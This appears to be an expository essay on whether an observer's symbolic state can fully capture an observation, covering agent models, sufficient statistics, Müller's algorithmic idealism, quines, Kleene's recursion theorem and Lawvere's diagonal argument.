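# Can an observation be fully captured by a symbolic state of the observer?

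## What would it mean to capture an observation in a symbolic state?

Formal models of agents in artificial intelligence and parts of physics treat an observation as a symbol. The observer receives one symbol from a fixed list, stores it, and acts on what it has stored. Symbols are convenient because anyone can copy, compare and compute with them. Logicians, physicists and philosophers have taken different approaches to the question of whether the stored symbol captures the whole observation or always leaves something out. They disagree partly because they use the same few words in different ways.

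### Observers, observations and symbols

An observer is a system, conscious or not, that takes in information about something and changes its own state accordingly. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a minimal observer as having a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs and a set of possible outputs. One rule determines the next state from the current state and an input, another determines the output from the state, and a boundary separates inside from outside. The outputs must also change the environment in a way that affects later inputs. A thermostat qualifies. Its inputs are Cold and Hot, and its states are ON and OFF. Cold moves it to ON and Hot moves it to OFF, whatever its previous state, so its state reflects only its latest reading. According to the paper, an electron does not qualify because it has no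 internal mechanism that updates on a measured input.

Other authors have different requirements for an observer. The physicist Carlo Rovelli counts any physical system with a definite state of motion as an observer. *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?* (2011) quotes this view and criticizes it for requiring too little. Immanuel (2026), in *Quantum Processes Under Epistemic Constraints*, requires an observer to be able to use language, but not to be human.

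An observation is the event in which an observer registers one of several possible outcomes. Hansen and Wolf (2018), in *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem*, use a stricter notion, taking an observation to be a special kind of experience that is in some sense verifiable. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017), by contrast, uses "observation" and "state of the observer" interchangeably for a single string of bits. That usage is useful for some purposes, but it makes the state capture the observation by definition. The question stays open only if we distinguish the event from the record it leaves.

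A symbol is a mark from a fixed, finite alphabet, and a string is a finite row of such marks. One can specify a symbol, and recognise it when it appears again, without knowing what, if anything, it stands for. A symbolic state, such as the contents of a computer's memory, is a state that one can write as a string.

A formal language is a set of strings defined by explicit rules, with no meaning attached. Hansen and Wolf write it as a triple $(S, R, P)$, where $S$ is the alphabet, $R$ the rules, and $P$ the set of strings that obey the rules. Suppose every line in a machine's log must be the name of an action followed by a whole number. Then "wait 21" belongs to the language and "21 wait wait" does not, and a program can check this without using the meaning of "wait". Immanuel's definition of a language adds a semantics, which is a way for a community of observers to interpret the well-formed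 sentences.

### The standard model of an agent

For example, a small robot might look after a greenhouse. Once a minute its thermometer gives it a whole number of degrees from −40 to 85, and the robot then opens the vent, closes it or waits. This minute the thermometer gives "21".

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe the usual way to model such a machine. It starts with an interface: a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions and a finite set $\mathcal{O}$ of observations, each with at least two members. For the robot, $\mathcal{A}$ has three members and $\mathcal{O}$ has 126. Agent and environment then take turns, and the result is a history of alternating symbols:

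$$A_1 O_1 A_2 O_2 A_3 O_3 \dots$$

The robot's history this morning might begin "wait, 21, wait, 22, open, 21". The agent is a function $\lambda$ that maps each history ending in an observation to a probability distribution over actions. The environment is a function $e$ that maps each history ending in an action to a probability distribution over observations. Models for reinforcement learning, such as the one in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), pair each observation with a numerical reward for the agent to learn from. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency* (2019), uses the same exchange of actions and observations.

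In this model, the observation enters as a finished symbol. The model begins after the warm air, sensor, voltage and rounding circuit have produced "21". The model is also symmetric, as Abel and colleagues point out. Swapping the sets $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The mathematics describes two parties exchanging symbols, and the person using the model decides which one is observing the other.

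A real robot usually keeps a smaller state instead of its whole history, and updates that state at each step from the old state and whatever has just happened. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), a study of decision-making when the agent cannot see the full state of its environment, describes this agent state as a compressed history. So "the symbolic state of the observer" may refer to the latest symbol alone, the full history, or the compressed version held in memory. The charitable reading is the largest string the observer has.

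### What "21" contains and what it omits

Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948, reprinted 1957), gave the standard account of how much information a symbol carries. He held that the meaning of a message is irrelevant to an engineer, and that what matters is that the message is "one selected from a set of possible messages". If all 126 readings were equally likely, each would carry $\log_2 126$, or just under 7 bits. If the greenhouse were at 21 degrees half the time, the reading "21" would carry only 1 bit. The amount depends on which other readings the thermometer could have given and how often, so one cannot work it out from the characters "2" and "1" alone.

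The symbol "21" leaves out much about the observation. Air at 20.6 degrees and air at 21.4 degrees both produce "21", as do a vast number of arrangements of the room's molecules. The symbol also doesn't include the unit, the sensor's height, or whether the sensor works. The rest of the history supplies some of the missing information. If the robot never skips a minute, the position of "21" in the sequence determines the minute at which it arrived.

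A reading can omit detail without being a failure. Stephen Wolfram's *Definitions of Observers* makes this kind of merging the defining feature of an observer. An observer treats many different states as the same, and temperature is one of the paper's examples. A thermometer would be no better if it reported the position of every molecule. The question is whether the robot's state contains the whole observation, the event in which the robot registered one of 126 outcomes, and not whether it contains everything about the air.

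### Six senses of complete capture

Even so narrowed, "complete" can mean at least six things.

A state captures an observation *predictively* if no further fact about the past would improve a forecast. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make this exact. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same predictive state when

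$$\Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h) = \Pr(\text{future observations} \mid \text{future actions}, h')$$

for every possible course of future actions. A predictive state is thus a class of histories whose differences make no difference to what comes next. If only the last two readings and the position of the vent bear on the greenhouse's future temperature, then a robot that remembers just these has captured its morning predictively.

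How much memory this takes depends on what the agent might do. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment has one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, another holds it fixed, and after either action the agent gets a noisy reading. If the reading is wrong one time in ten, a 0 after a reset puts the probability that the bit is 0 at 0.9. If the agent then holds the bit, a second 0 raises the probability to about 0.988, a third to about 0.999, and each further 0 raises it again. There are therefore infinitely many predictive states, and no memory of fixed size can represent them all. A finite string works if it can grow, because the agent only needs to record the number of 0s minus the number of 1s since the reset. If the agent never holds more than twice before it resets, a handful of states is enough. Baltieri and colleagues also caution that a state sufficient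 for predicting the thermometer may not be sufficient for predicting the robot's own next action.

In a much stricter sense, a state captures an observation *physically* if it fixes the observer's whole physical condition at the moment of observing. The robot's "21" does not specify the charge in its battery, the heat in its motor or the exact voltage that its circuit rounded off. Müller (2017) comes close to this sense in *Law without law*. He models the state of an observer as a finite string of 0s and 1s that covers all her memory and momentary observations, conscious or not. As a first picture, he suggests a raw dump of the information in a human brain, scanned in all functionally relevant detail. He leaves open how fine the scan should be and where the brain ends, because his theory does not need an answer.

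A state captures an observation *accessibly* if the observer itself can obtain the string. An engineer with a cable can copy the robot's entire memory, while the robot's own program may be able to read only the temperature log. Müller gives the example of an insect crawling along the edge of a table. Its nervous system may contain enough information to reveal the edge, although the insect is unaware of it. The same gap appears in physicists' thought experiments on self-measurement. As Hansen and Wolf describe them, a theorist assigns a state to an observer, who then tries to find that state by measuring himself.

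To capture an observation *semantically*, the state would have to determine what its own symbols mean. Nothing in the robot's "21" makes it a temperature in Celsius rather than one in Fahrenheit or the number of a greenhouse bay. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named a version of this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it as the problem of how an artificial system's representations could have meaning independently of how outsiders such as humans interpret them. Harnad's example is a person who knows no language and has a Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more Chinese. Müller accepts the point for his own bit strings. He writes that their 0s and 1s mean nothing in isolation, and he compares them to the coordinates of a point in spacetime, which mean something only relative to a coordinate system.

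Suppose next that two robots of the same make stand in two identical greenhouses, with identical memories. Both memories contain "21", and neither is enough to determine which robot it belongs to. They lack self-locating information, meaning information about which observer one is, or where and when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. A state that included this information would capture the observation *indexically*, after the words philosophers call indexicals, such as "I", "here" and "now". Duplicates like these also come up in cosmology, where, as Müller notes, researchers discuss universes so large that they contain many copies of every observer.

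Finally, a state might capture an observation *experientially*, by conveying what the observation is like for the observer. The robot's log would read "21" whether the warmth felt pleasant to it or like nothing at all. Much of the formal literature sets this sense aside on purpose. Elshatlawy and colleagues hold that a minimal observer need not be conscious. Müller excludes the question from his theory, remarking that a computer scientist can study the information in a digitised painting without deciding what it depicts or whether it is beautiful.

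A state can be complete in one of the six senses but not in another. Suppose a robot overwrites its log every hour. A perfect inventory of its parts at noon would be physically complete, but it might be predictively poor, because the dawn readings, which would have improved the robot's forecast, have left no trace in the machine. A robot may also be able to read every bit of its own memory even if that memory doesn't determine what any bit means. So an argument against one kind of completeness does not necessarily count against the others. For example, a proof that no machine can store a full description of itself would not make the robot's forecast for the next minute any worse.

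### The one who reads the "21"

An engineer chose to have the robot's thermometer report whole degrees from −40 to 85 rather than "cold", "mild" or "hot". In the evening she reads the log, takes "21" to be the air temperature, and checks the sensor if the number seems wrong. In this role she is the non-symbolic observer, the one who makes, reads and checks symbols, as opposed to any symbol that stands for the observer inside a model. She could add such a symbol by having the log record "operator 7" whenever she is in the greenhouse. The model would then contain a symbol for her, but she would still be the one who reads it.

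"Non-symbolic observer" names a role, and the name alone does not imply that whoever fills the role is beyond physics or description. A larger model might fully describe the engineer, including how the engineer reads the symbols, and the robot might take over the role for its own symbols. But in models as people use them, somebody fills the role. *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?* makes this point about measurement in physics. One can describe an interaction between an observer and a system as a transfer of information in Shannon's sense only from the standpoint of a second observer, or of a theorist who stipulates what counts as "observer" and "system".

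Whether a symbolic state can completely capture an observation therefore depends partly on whether, in each of the six senses, the string needs a reader. Livadas (2007), in *The expressional limits of formal languages in the notion of observation*, looks for the point at which formal description of an observation fails. Hansen and Wolf argue that no formal language fully captures an observer's account of experience, though they concede that they have not proved this. Müller instead takes the observer's string as the primitive notion, drops the assumption of an external world, and asks how much of physics he can recover from the string alone.

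## Why might the observer's symbolic state be enough?

An observer can throw away most of what has happened to it and still forecast as well as if it had kept everything. Suppose a gambler knows that a coin lands heads either with chance 0.8 or with chance 0.2, and thinks the two equally likely before the first throw. The coin lands heads, heads, tails. If the chance of heads is 0.8, the probability of this run is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If it is 0.2, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the gambler has the 0.8 coin is now

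$$\frac{0.128}{0.128+0.032}=0.8,$$

and the chance of heads on the next throw is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are $4^{h-t}$ to 1, regardless of the order of the throws. The gambler can therefore forget the individual throws and keep only the whole number $d = h - t$, which captures them predictively. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic because it retains everything in the data that bears on the unknown quantity, here the type of coin.

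The number $d$ is a poor record of the throws. It equals 1 after heads, heads, tails, and also after a single throw of heads, so a gambler who has kept only $d$ cannot tell how many throws there were or how the last one landed.

Whether a summary is sufficient also depends on the hypotheses. Suppose the gambler allows for a trick coin that strictly alternates, starting with heads, and gives each of the three coins a probability of one third. After heads, tails, heads, the probability of the trick coin is about 0.86, and the chance of heads next is only about 0.09. After heads, heads, tails, the trick coin is impossible and the chance of heads next is 0.68, as before. Both sequences have the same $d$, so $d$ is no longer enough. The gambler must also store the number of throws and one bit for whether they have fit the trick coin's pattern so far. The stored string is then longer, but it is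 still a symbolic state.

### Observers that merge differences

Wolfram's *Observer Theory* bases a general account of observers on this kind of forgetting, which merges many states of the world into one that a finite mind can use. In one example, a piston measures the pressure of a gas. Each molecule that hits the piston dents it slightly, but the forces inside the piston are much stronger than those in the gas, so it moves as one rigid object. Its movement reflects the total push and nothing about the individual molecules. Similarly, in vision, the brain's network settles into the same final state after most small changes to an image, although near a borderline a small change can tip it into another.

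Wolfram considers some merging of states essential to observation, though a device that gave the same output for every input would observe nothing useful. He claims that the core laws of twentieth-century physics seem to follow from his model of the universe if we assume observers who can do only limited computation and who believe that they persist through time. Nobody can establish from outside whether a system has an inner impression of the world, so he calls it a "philosophical approximation" to treat any system that merges enough states as an observer.

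Elshatlawy and colleagues give their minimal observer two functions, $f: X\times Y\to X$ for the next state and $g: X\to Z$ for the output, where $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are the sets of states, inputs and outputs. The past can therefore affect the observer's future behaviour only through its present state and its later inputs. The gambler's counter has both functions. Its states are the whole numbers, heads adds one, tails subtracts one, and $g$ turns the total into a bet. The definition also requires outputs to affect later inputs, and the counter fails only because its bets do not influence later throws. The greenhouse robot qualifies because opening the vent changes the temperature it will read.

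Elshatlawy and colleagues connect this definition to an older idea in physics. Hugh Everett, who originated the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, modelled observers as automatic machines that store measurement results in their own physical state. James Hartle later described "information gathering and utilizing systems", which keep a time-ordered memory and use it to make decisions. In both models an observer's role in physics depends on its records and not on its awareness. But the definition assumes, rather than proves, that observers have symbolic states. It requires $X$ to be finite or countably infinite, so one can number the states and write each number as a string.

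### Algorithmic probability

A longer string helped the gambler cope with the trick coin, but only after the gambler had thought of trick coins. Müller uses a method of prediction that covers every computable pattern from the start. The method begins with a monotone Turing machine, a computer that reads bits one at a time from an input tape and prints bits on an output tape, never erasing what it has printed. A *universal* monotone machine, $U$, can imitate any other when its input begins with the right instructions.

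Now let a fair coin decide every input bit. The algorithmic probability of a string $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$\mathbf{M}_U(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over every program $p$ such that the machine has read exactly the bits of $p$ when it prints the last bit of $x$. The length of $p$ is $\ell(p)$, so $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the probability that the coin flips produce $p$. Short programs contribute most to the sum, since a ten-bit program turns up once in 1,024 attempts and a twenty-bit program about once in a million. A string of a million zeros therefore has a much higher algorithmic probability than a patternless string of a thousand bits, whose shortest program has to list nearly all of its bits.

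The machine might print $x$ and then nothing more, so the probabilities of $x0$ and $x1$ can add up to less than that of $x$. Müller rescales them. The chance that the next bit is $a$, given $x$, becomes

$$\mathbf{P}_U(a\mid x)=\frac{\mathbf{M}_U(xa)}{\mathbf{M}_U(x0)+\mathbf{M}_U(x1)}.$$

The gambler gave each of two coins a starting weight of one half. Algorithmic probability gives a starting weight to every computable process. Let $\mu$ be such a process, meaning a rule that a program can use to calculate the probability of any string of bits, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ produce bits with those probabilities. Then for every string $x$,

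$$\mathbf{M}_U(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

If the bits come from $\mu$, then with probability one the probability that $\mathbf{M}_U$ assigns to the next bit converges to the true probability as the string grows. This method is called Solomonoff induction. For instance, if a source prints only 1s, the method's probability for a 0 after $n$ ones is roughly $1/n$ for most $n$. The method needs the whole string in its original order, because any computable pattern in that order might matter.

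### Müller's law for observer states

Solomonoff induction is a tool for making predictions about an unknown world. Müller turns it into a law of nature and does not assume an external world. If the observer's state is now the string $x$, its next state is $x$ followed by the bit $a$ with probability $\mathbf{P}_U(a\mid x)$. This probability is not a degree of belief, and it applies even to observers that cannot reason. "Next" does not refer to any clock outside the observer.

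Müller's later *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) presents the strings as one preliminary version, the "bit model", of a more general view. He now calls the states "self states", and his first postulate is that an agent's self state determines everything there is to say about the agent at that moment, including whatever one can infer about its past and future. On this postulate, the state captures an observation completely in nearly every sense, although Müller leaves aside what a state feels like.

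Müller is motivated by cases in which an observer can't use physics to predict what they will experience. In one, a dying patient has arranged for a company to scan her brain and run a simulation of her. She asks whether she will wake up in the simulation. Her doctor can describe the body, the scanner and the computer completely without answering her question. Asking the simulated patient afterwards wouldn't help, because she would say she had woken up either way. Müller thinks the question must have an answer, at least a probabilistic one. The predictions of Solomonoff induction agree with those of physics in the laboratory, provided the laws of physics are computable, and it also gives probabilities where physics gives none.

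### How an external world appears

One would expect a theory without a world to make experience chaotic. Müller proves a theorem that points the other way. For any computable process $\mu$, with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$,

$$\mathbf{P}_U(b\mid x_1\dots x_n)-\mu(b\mid x_1\dots x_n)\ \longrightarrow\ 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

for both values of the next bit $b$. The proof is short. By Solomonoff's result, the sequences on which the two sets of chances converge have total probability one under $\mu$. By the inequality above, the observer's own law gives any set of sequences at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. So convergence has at least that probability under the observer's law.

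When this happens, the observer's string develops as if a short program were producing it. The machine reads the program, then reads random bits, works on them in its memory and occasionally prints a bit. The printed string is only a small part of this larger process, which has simple rules and started in a simple state. It would help an observer, whom Müller calls Alice, to model the whole process instead of only her own string. People do this, in effect, when they infer from the signals in their eyes that a tiger is nearby and run. Müller identifies the larger process with what Alice calls the external world, and its simple start with what looks to her like a Big Bang. She should not expect to find the machine's tapes in that world, because the same computation can run on machines of very different designs.

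The theorem guarantees each world only a minimum probability, which can be tiny. If the shortest program for a world, including Alice's place in it, were 100 bits long, the minimum would be about $10^{-30}$. Simpler worlds have a higher minimum, but a minimum for each world does not show that some simple world is likely to appear. Müller does not know whether convergence to some computable process is certain.

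Müller also proves that regularities tend to persist. If a program can run a yes-or-no test on the string, the string can always continue to pass, and it has passed at every step so far, then the probability that it passes at the next step approaches one as the number of steps grows. This raises an old puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Up to step $N$, a string of 1s passes both the test "the last bit is 1" and the test "the last bit is 1 up to step $N$ and 0 afterwards", but the two tests require different bits after that. Müller answers that the simpler regularity stabilises much sooner, and that the theorem concerns only the long run.

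The theory recovers other people in the same way. Suppose Alice's world contains her friend Bob, whose brain carries a string. The laws of her world give the chances of what she will see happen to Bob, and Müller's law gives the chances of what Bob will experience. In ordinary physics these chances are trivially the same, but Müller has to prove that they converge as Bob's string grows. They agree closely when the string is much more complex than the shortest program for Bob's behaviour in Alice's world. If the string is too simple, Alice may see Bob watch the sun rise while he probably experiences something else. Müller now calls such a figure a "probabilistic changeling" and accepts this as a consequence of the theory, but a reader who finds it absurd has a reason to reject the postulates.

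### Which copy am I?

The two robots with identical memories in identical greenhouses each seemed not to know which robot it was, but on Müller's theory there is no such fact to know. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) is a debate about the theory in which the philosopher Kelvin McQueen defends an external world and Müller rejects one. Müller holds that an observer is a pattern that both robots merely represent, so asking which robot the observer really is would be like asking whether the number five is the fingers of the left hand or those of the right.

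Müller applies this to Boltzmann brains, brains that random fluctuations assemble for a moment, complete with false memories. In some models of the universe they vastly outnumber ordinary brains, so counting copies would suggest that you are probably one and will shortly see your surroundings dissolve. Müller replies that the number of copies is irrelevant, because the chance of the next state depends on how well it continues the regularities in the present one. A normal day on Earth continues them much better than dissolving surroundings would.

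McQueen objects that the state is supposed to contain unconscious information too, such as the table edge that Müller's insect has not noticed. A Boltzmann brain's state might likewise contain traces of the chaos around it, and then disintegration would be the natural continuation. Müller answers that in the vast majority of these cases the brain and its surroundings are almost uncorrelated. Nothing in the brain's state helps to compress the chaotic bits that follow, so their probability is very small. He grants that the unconscious part of some states does lead to a surprise.

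McQueen objects more generally that it's unclear what the chances are chances *of*. If selves travel from string to string, one could count them, and Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains relies on there being no such count. If selves are only groupings of strings, something has to connect the strings in a group, and strings outside space and time have no continuity to connect them. Müller responds by doing without selves. He treats "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question and does not define "me", much as working physicists use quantum theory without defining "measurement". That is a reasonable way to get predictions out of a theory, but it means he presupposes a first person who has the state and does not derive one from the string.

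### Does the choice of machine matter?

Algorithmic probability depends on the universal machine $U$, and there are infinitely many to choose from. For any particular string, a suitable choice can make the chance of the next bit almost any number between zero and one. Müller replies that one may choose any universal machine but must then keep it, and that the theory predicts only what holds for all of them. For two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there are fixed positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that

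$$c\,\mathbf{M}_U(x)\le \mathbf{M}_V(x)\le C\,\mathbf{M}_U(x)$$

for every string $x$, however long. McQueen and Müller compare this with a fair coin and a slightly biased one. If the biased coin lands heads with chance 0.51, it is about 400 million times as likely as the fair coin to give a thousand heads in a row, and the ratio keeps growing with more throws. Between two universal machines the ratio can never leave its fixed bounds.

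Müller also appeals to history. Physicists once expected a theory to fix the outcome of every experiment, but after quantum theory they accepted probabilities instead. He asks them to go further and accept a set of probability distributions, because he thinks nature "simply does not carry enough structure" to single one out. This is consistent, but it means his theory gives no definite probability for any single step, whereas the gambler's state gave a chance of exactly 0.68 after three throws. The theory's firm predictions concern long strings, and the constants may be so large that those strings have to be very long.

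### Is the string the experience?

No theorem connects an experience with a string. Müller postulates the connection, and Hansen and Wolf would not accept it, given their doubts about formal languages. Müller defends it in part by arguing that the particular bits don't matter, only how states relate to one another through computation. Swapping every 0 and 1, so that 1011 becomes 0100, leaves the full set of algorithmic probabilities unchanged. So does any other computable recoding that a program can undo and that preserves the order in which the bits arrived. This means nobody has to interpret each 0 and 1, but it does not explain why an observation should be encodable in bits at all.

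Müller argues from robustness that the observer's symbolic state might be enough. A person who functions reliably cannot depend on arbitrarily fine physical detail, so a finite classical description should contain everything that matters to them, including conscious experience. He presents this as a working assumption and notes that others dispute it. He also hopes for an indirect test, since a theory that recovers ordinary physics would deserve some trust in cases that nobody can check from outside.

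That test cannot settle the point about experience, because the agreement with physics holds for any growing string that a computable process produces. Müller's own examples include a camera that films Times Square onto a hard disc. The mathematics would work equally well if the string were only a record of an observation and the observation were something more. In *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised 2026), Sienicki similarly concludes that the theory's strongest results belong to one particular model and that its wider empirical and metaphysical status remains open.

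Müller acknowledges a further defect in that model. Its states only grow, so its observers never forget. People do forget, and so does the gambler who keeps only $d$. Müller calls these postulates "deficient" and regards them as an approximation for cases where forgetting is negligible. He is working on a replacement.

### A law that nobody can compute

In Müller's theory, algorithmic probability determines what happens to observers, whether or not they can calculate it. No program can calculate it exactly. A program can approach $\mathbf{M}_U(x)$ from below, but it cannot in general determine how close it is. The theory would be useless if observers had to work out their future this way, but Müller answers that in practice they predict by modelling the computable world that appears around them.

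This reply protects the law but limits the sense in which the state is enough. The state is enough for an imagined outsider who has all of it and an unlimited ability to predict, but Alice has neither. Even if the law were computable, she could not work out her exact chances from her own state unless she knew the whole state, including its unconscious parts. Müller says an observer can hardly hold a complete description of itself, and suspects "a kind of Gödelian impossibility in principle".

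## Can a system contain a complete description of itself?

The most familiar argument for Müller's suspicion is a regress. A system's complete description of itself would be part of the system, so it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, without end.

The philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated the regress with a map in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. Suppose someone levels a patch of ground in England and draws on it a perfect map of the country, down to the smallest marking. The map is now one of the markings on the surface of England, so it must contain a smaller map of England, which must contain a smaller one, and so on. If the series ended in a map with no map inside it, the original map would not be perfect.

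The problem also arises when a system describes itself over time. The hero of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* is writing the story of his own life. In Svozil's retelling in *Physical Unknowables*, Shandy could publish two volumes a year, but they would cover much less time than he spent writing them, so he falls further and further behind. Bertrand Russell made a paradox out of the story, and in 1950 Karl Popper discussed it in two early papers on self-reference in physics.

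### What the regress leaves open

Suppose Shandy needs a year to write up each day of his life. If he lived forever, he would write up day $n$ in year $n$, so he would eventually describe every day. But his autobiography would not be complete on any date.

Royce did not think that his map was contradictory either. He noted that the maps within maps would cluster around a point whose position one could determine exactly. A one-dimensional version makes this easy to check. Take a straight road 1,000 metres long and paint a map of it, at one tenth of full size, on the stretch from metre 600 to metre 700. The map shows the point $x$ at

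$$m(x)=600+\frac{x}{10}.$$

The map of the map runs from metre 660 to metre 670, the next from 666 to 667, and the next from 666.6 to 666.7. They converge on $666\tfrac{2}{3}$, which is a fixed point of $m$ because the map shows that point at its own location. There are infinitely many maps, but one short formula specifies all of them.

Royce connected the map with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity. Dedekind called a system infinite if its elements can be matched one to one with the elements of a proper part of it, as doubling matches the whole numbers with the even numbers. No finite system allows this, so a perfect map inside its own territory needs infinitely many parts. Royce conceded that nobody could build one.

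The regress rules out a finite system containing a picture of itself that has a separate element for each element of the system. But a description can also be a set of instructions, and instructions can be much shorter than what they produce.

### A program that prints itself

Consider this English instruction:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

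Anyone who follows it will print the instruction itself, complete with the part in quotation marks. Programmers call a program that does this a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The first half of the line stores a 16-character text under the name `s`. The second half, `print(s%s)`, uses that text as a template, inserts the same text into it, and prints the result. In the template, `%r` marks where the text is inserted, with its quotation marks, and `%%` produces a single percent sign. The output therefore begins with `s=`, continues with the stored text in quotation marks, and ends with `;print(s%s)`. The program has printed all 31 characters of the original line without opening the file that contains it.

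The stored text contains a two-character placeholder instead of a full copy of itself, which avoids the regress. The program fills in the placeholder by using the text a second time.

A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene makes this trick available to every program. Number all programs, and write $\varphi_e$ for the function that program $e$ computes. (Where the program runs forever, the function has no value.) Let $f$ be any computable rule that turns each program number into a program number. Kleene's recursion theorem states that for some $e$,

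$$\varphi_e=\varphi_{f(e)}.$$

Suppose a programmer wants a program that counts the digits in its own number. She writes a digit-counting program with a gap for a number, and lets $f(e)$ be the number of the program that results from putting $e$ in the gap. By the theorem, there is an $e$ for which programs $e$ and $f(e)$ behave identically, so program $e$ counts the digits in $e$. Since one can recover a program's text from its number, any program can be written to use its own text.

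Higuchi (2025) gives a short proof in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*. For each $x$, let $q(x)$ be the number of this program: "Run program $x$ on the input $x$. If it halts, treat the result as a program number, and run that program on the input you were given." We can calculate $q(x)$ by writing this program out, without running it. Now let $b$ be a program that computes $f(q(x))$ from $x$, and let $e=q(b)$. Program $e$ first runs program $b$ on the input $b$, which gives $f(q(b))=f(e)$. It then does whatever program $f(e)$ does, as the theorem requires.

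The two programs behave identically, but their text may differ. For example, if $f$ adds 1 to every number, then no $e$ equals $f(e)$, but by the theorem there are still two programs with consecutive numbers that compute the same function.

Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, applies this result to physics and concludes that a deterministic system that can run any program can contain a complete theory of itself. Svozil adds that the system may not be able to obtain this theory, because no general method can infer a system's rules from its behaviour. The recursion theorem shows how to construct a program that has access to its own description, but it does not help an observer discover its own program by watching itself.

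### Von Neumann's machine

The mathematician John von Neumann used a description twice in his design for a machine that reproduces. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes the first version, which floats on a lake among an unlimited supply of parts. Some parts are switches, sensors and rigid girders, and others can move, cut or join parts. The machine stores its data on a tape made of a zigzag of girders, where an extra girder at a joint represents a 1 and its absence represents a 0.

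A constructing machine reads a list of parts and connections from its tape, picks the parts out of the water and assembles them. If the tape lists the constructing machine's own parts and connections, the machine builds a second constructing machine. It then makes a new tape, copies the 0s and 1s onto it without interpreting them, and attaches it to the second machine, which can now do the same.

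The list on the tape describes the machine but not the tape. Adding the tape to the list would start Royce's regress, which *From Idea to Reality* says the machine avoids by using the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy. On its own, the tape is a row of girders, and it works as a description only because the constructor uses it in both ways. The machine therefore reads its own symbols, at least in the sense that it builds what they specify.

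Von Neumann later moved the design to a grid of square cells, each with 29 possible states, because he could give exact rules for it. Pesavento notes in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* that the tape in this version describes an arrangement of cells at rest. It does not record what the machine is doing halfway through building its copy. Similarly, the quine prints its own fixed text but not the changing contents of the computer's memory while it runs.

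### Counting states

The changing state is harder to record because a memory with fewer bits than the system has too few distinct records, a limit that does not depend on self-reference. For example, a memory of $n$ bits can hold $2^n$ different records, but a system of $n+1$ bits has $2^{n+1}$ states, so at least two states must share a record.

Suppose a small robot's complete state is 10 bits, 7 of which form its log. The robot has 1,024 possible states and the log has 128 possible contents, so each possible log corresponds to eight states on average. A cleverer encoding would change which states share a log, but it couldn't give each state its own. The same limit applies to physical capture by an observer inside a system, because the observer is a proper part of the system and has fewer bits than the whole.

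The argument has two exceptions. The first is a system that never enters most of its possible states, because its memory may be large enough to describe the rest. For example, if the three bits outside the robot's log always copied the first three bits inside it, the log would determine the whole state. The second exception is an infinite memory. If bit 2 in an endless row of bits copies bit 1, bit 4 copies bit 2, bit 6 copies bit 3, and so on, the even-numbered bits form a perfect record of the entire row, including themselves, just as Royce's map includes a map of itself.

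### The diagonal argument

Infinite memory does not help against the diagonal argument, which concerns what a set of descriptions can express. Suppose that three programs, numbered 0, 1 and 2, each answer yes (1) or no (0) when they receive the number of any of the three:

| | on 0 | on 1 | on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 |
| Program 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

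The diagonal, in bold, holds each program's answer about itself: 0, 1, 0. Flipping each answer gives 1, 0, 1. None of the three programs gives this row, because program 0 differs from it on 0, program 1 on 1, and program 2 on 2. One could add a program 3 that answers 1, 0, 1 about the first three programs, but it would also have to answer about itself, and flipping the longer diagonal would produce another missing row.

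In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere found the general statement. Let $A$ be the set that labels both the rows and the columns, let $B$ be the set of possible entries, and let $E(a,x)$ be the entry in row $a$ and column $x$. Lawvere's theorem, in its version for sets, states that if every function from $A$ to $B$ appears as a row, then every function $g$ from $B$ to itself has a fixed point. To prove it, apply $g$ to the diagonal, which gives the function $h(x)=g(E(x,x))$. By assumption, $h$ is some row $a$. In column $a$ we then have

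$$E(a,a)=h(a)=g(E(a,a)),$$

so $g$ leaves $E(a,a)$ unchanged. Flipping 0 and 1 leaves neither value unchanged. It follows that no table of 0s and 1s contains every possible row, even if the table is infinite.

Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, reads this as a limit on how far any collection of things can describe its own properties. He also shows that the diagonal is only the most convenient place to make the changes. In the table above, flipping program 0's answer on 1, program 1's answer on 2 and program 2's answer on 0 gives the row 1, 1, 1, which is also missing from the table, even though this construction uses no program's answer about itself. Yanofsky asks, but does not answer, whether self-reference really plays a role in these theorems.

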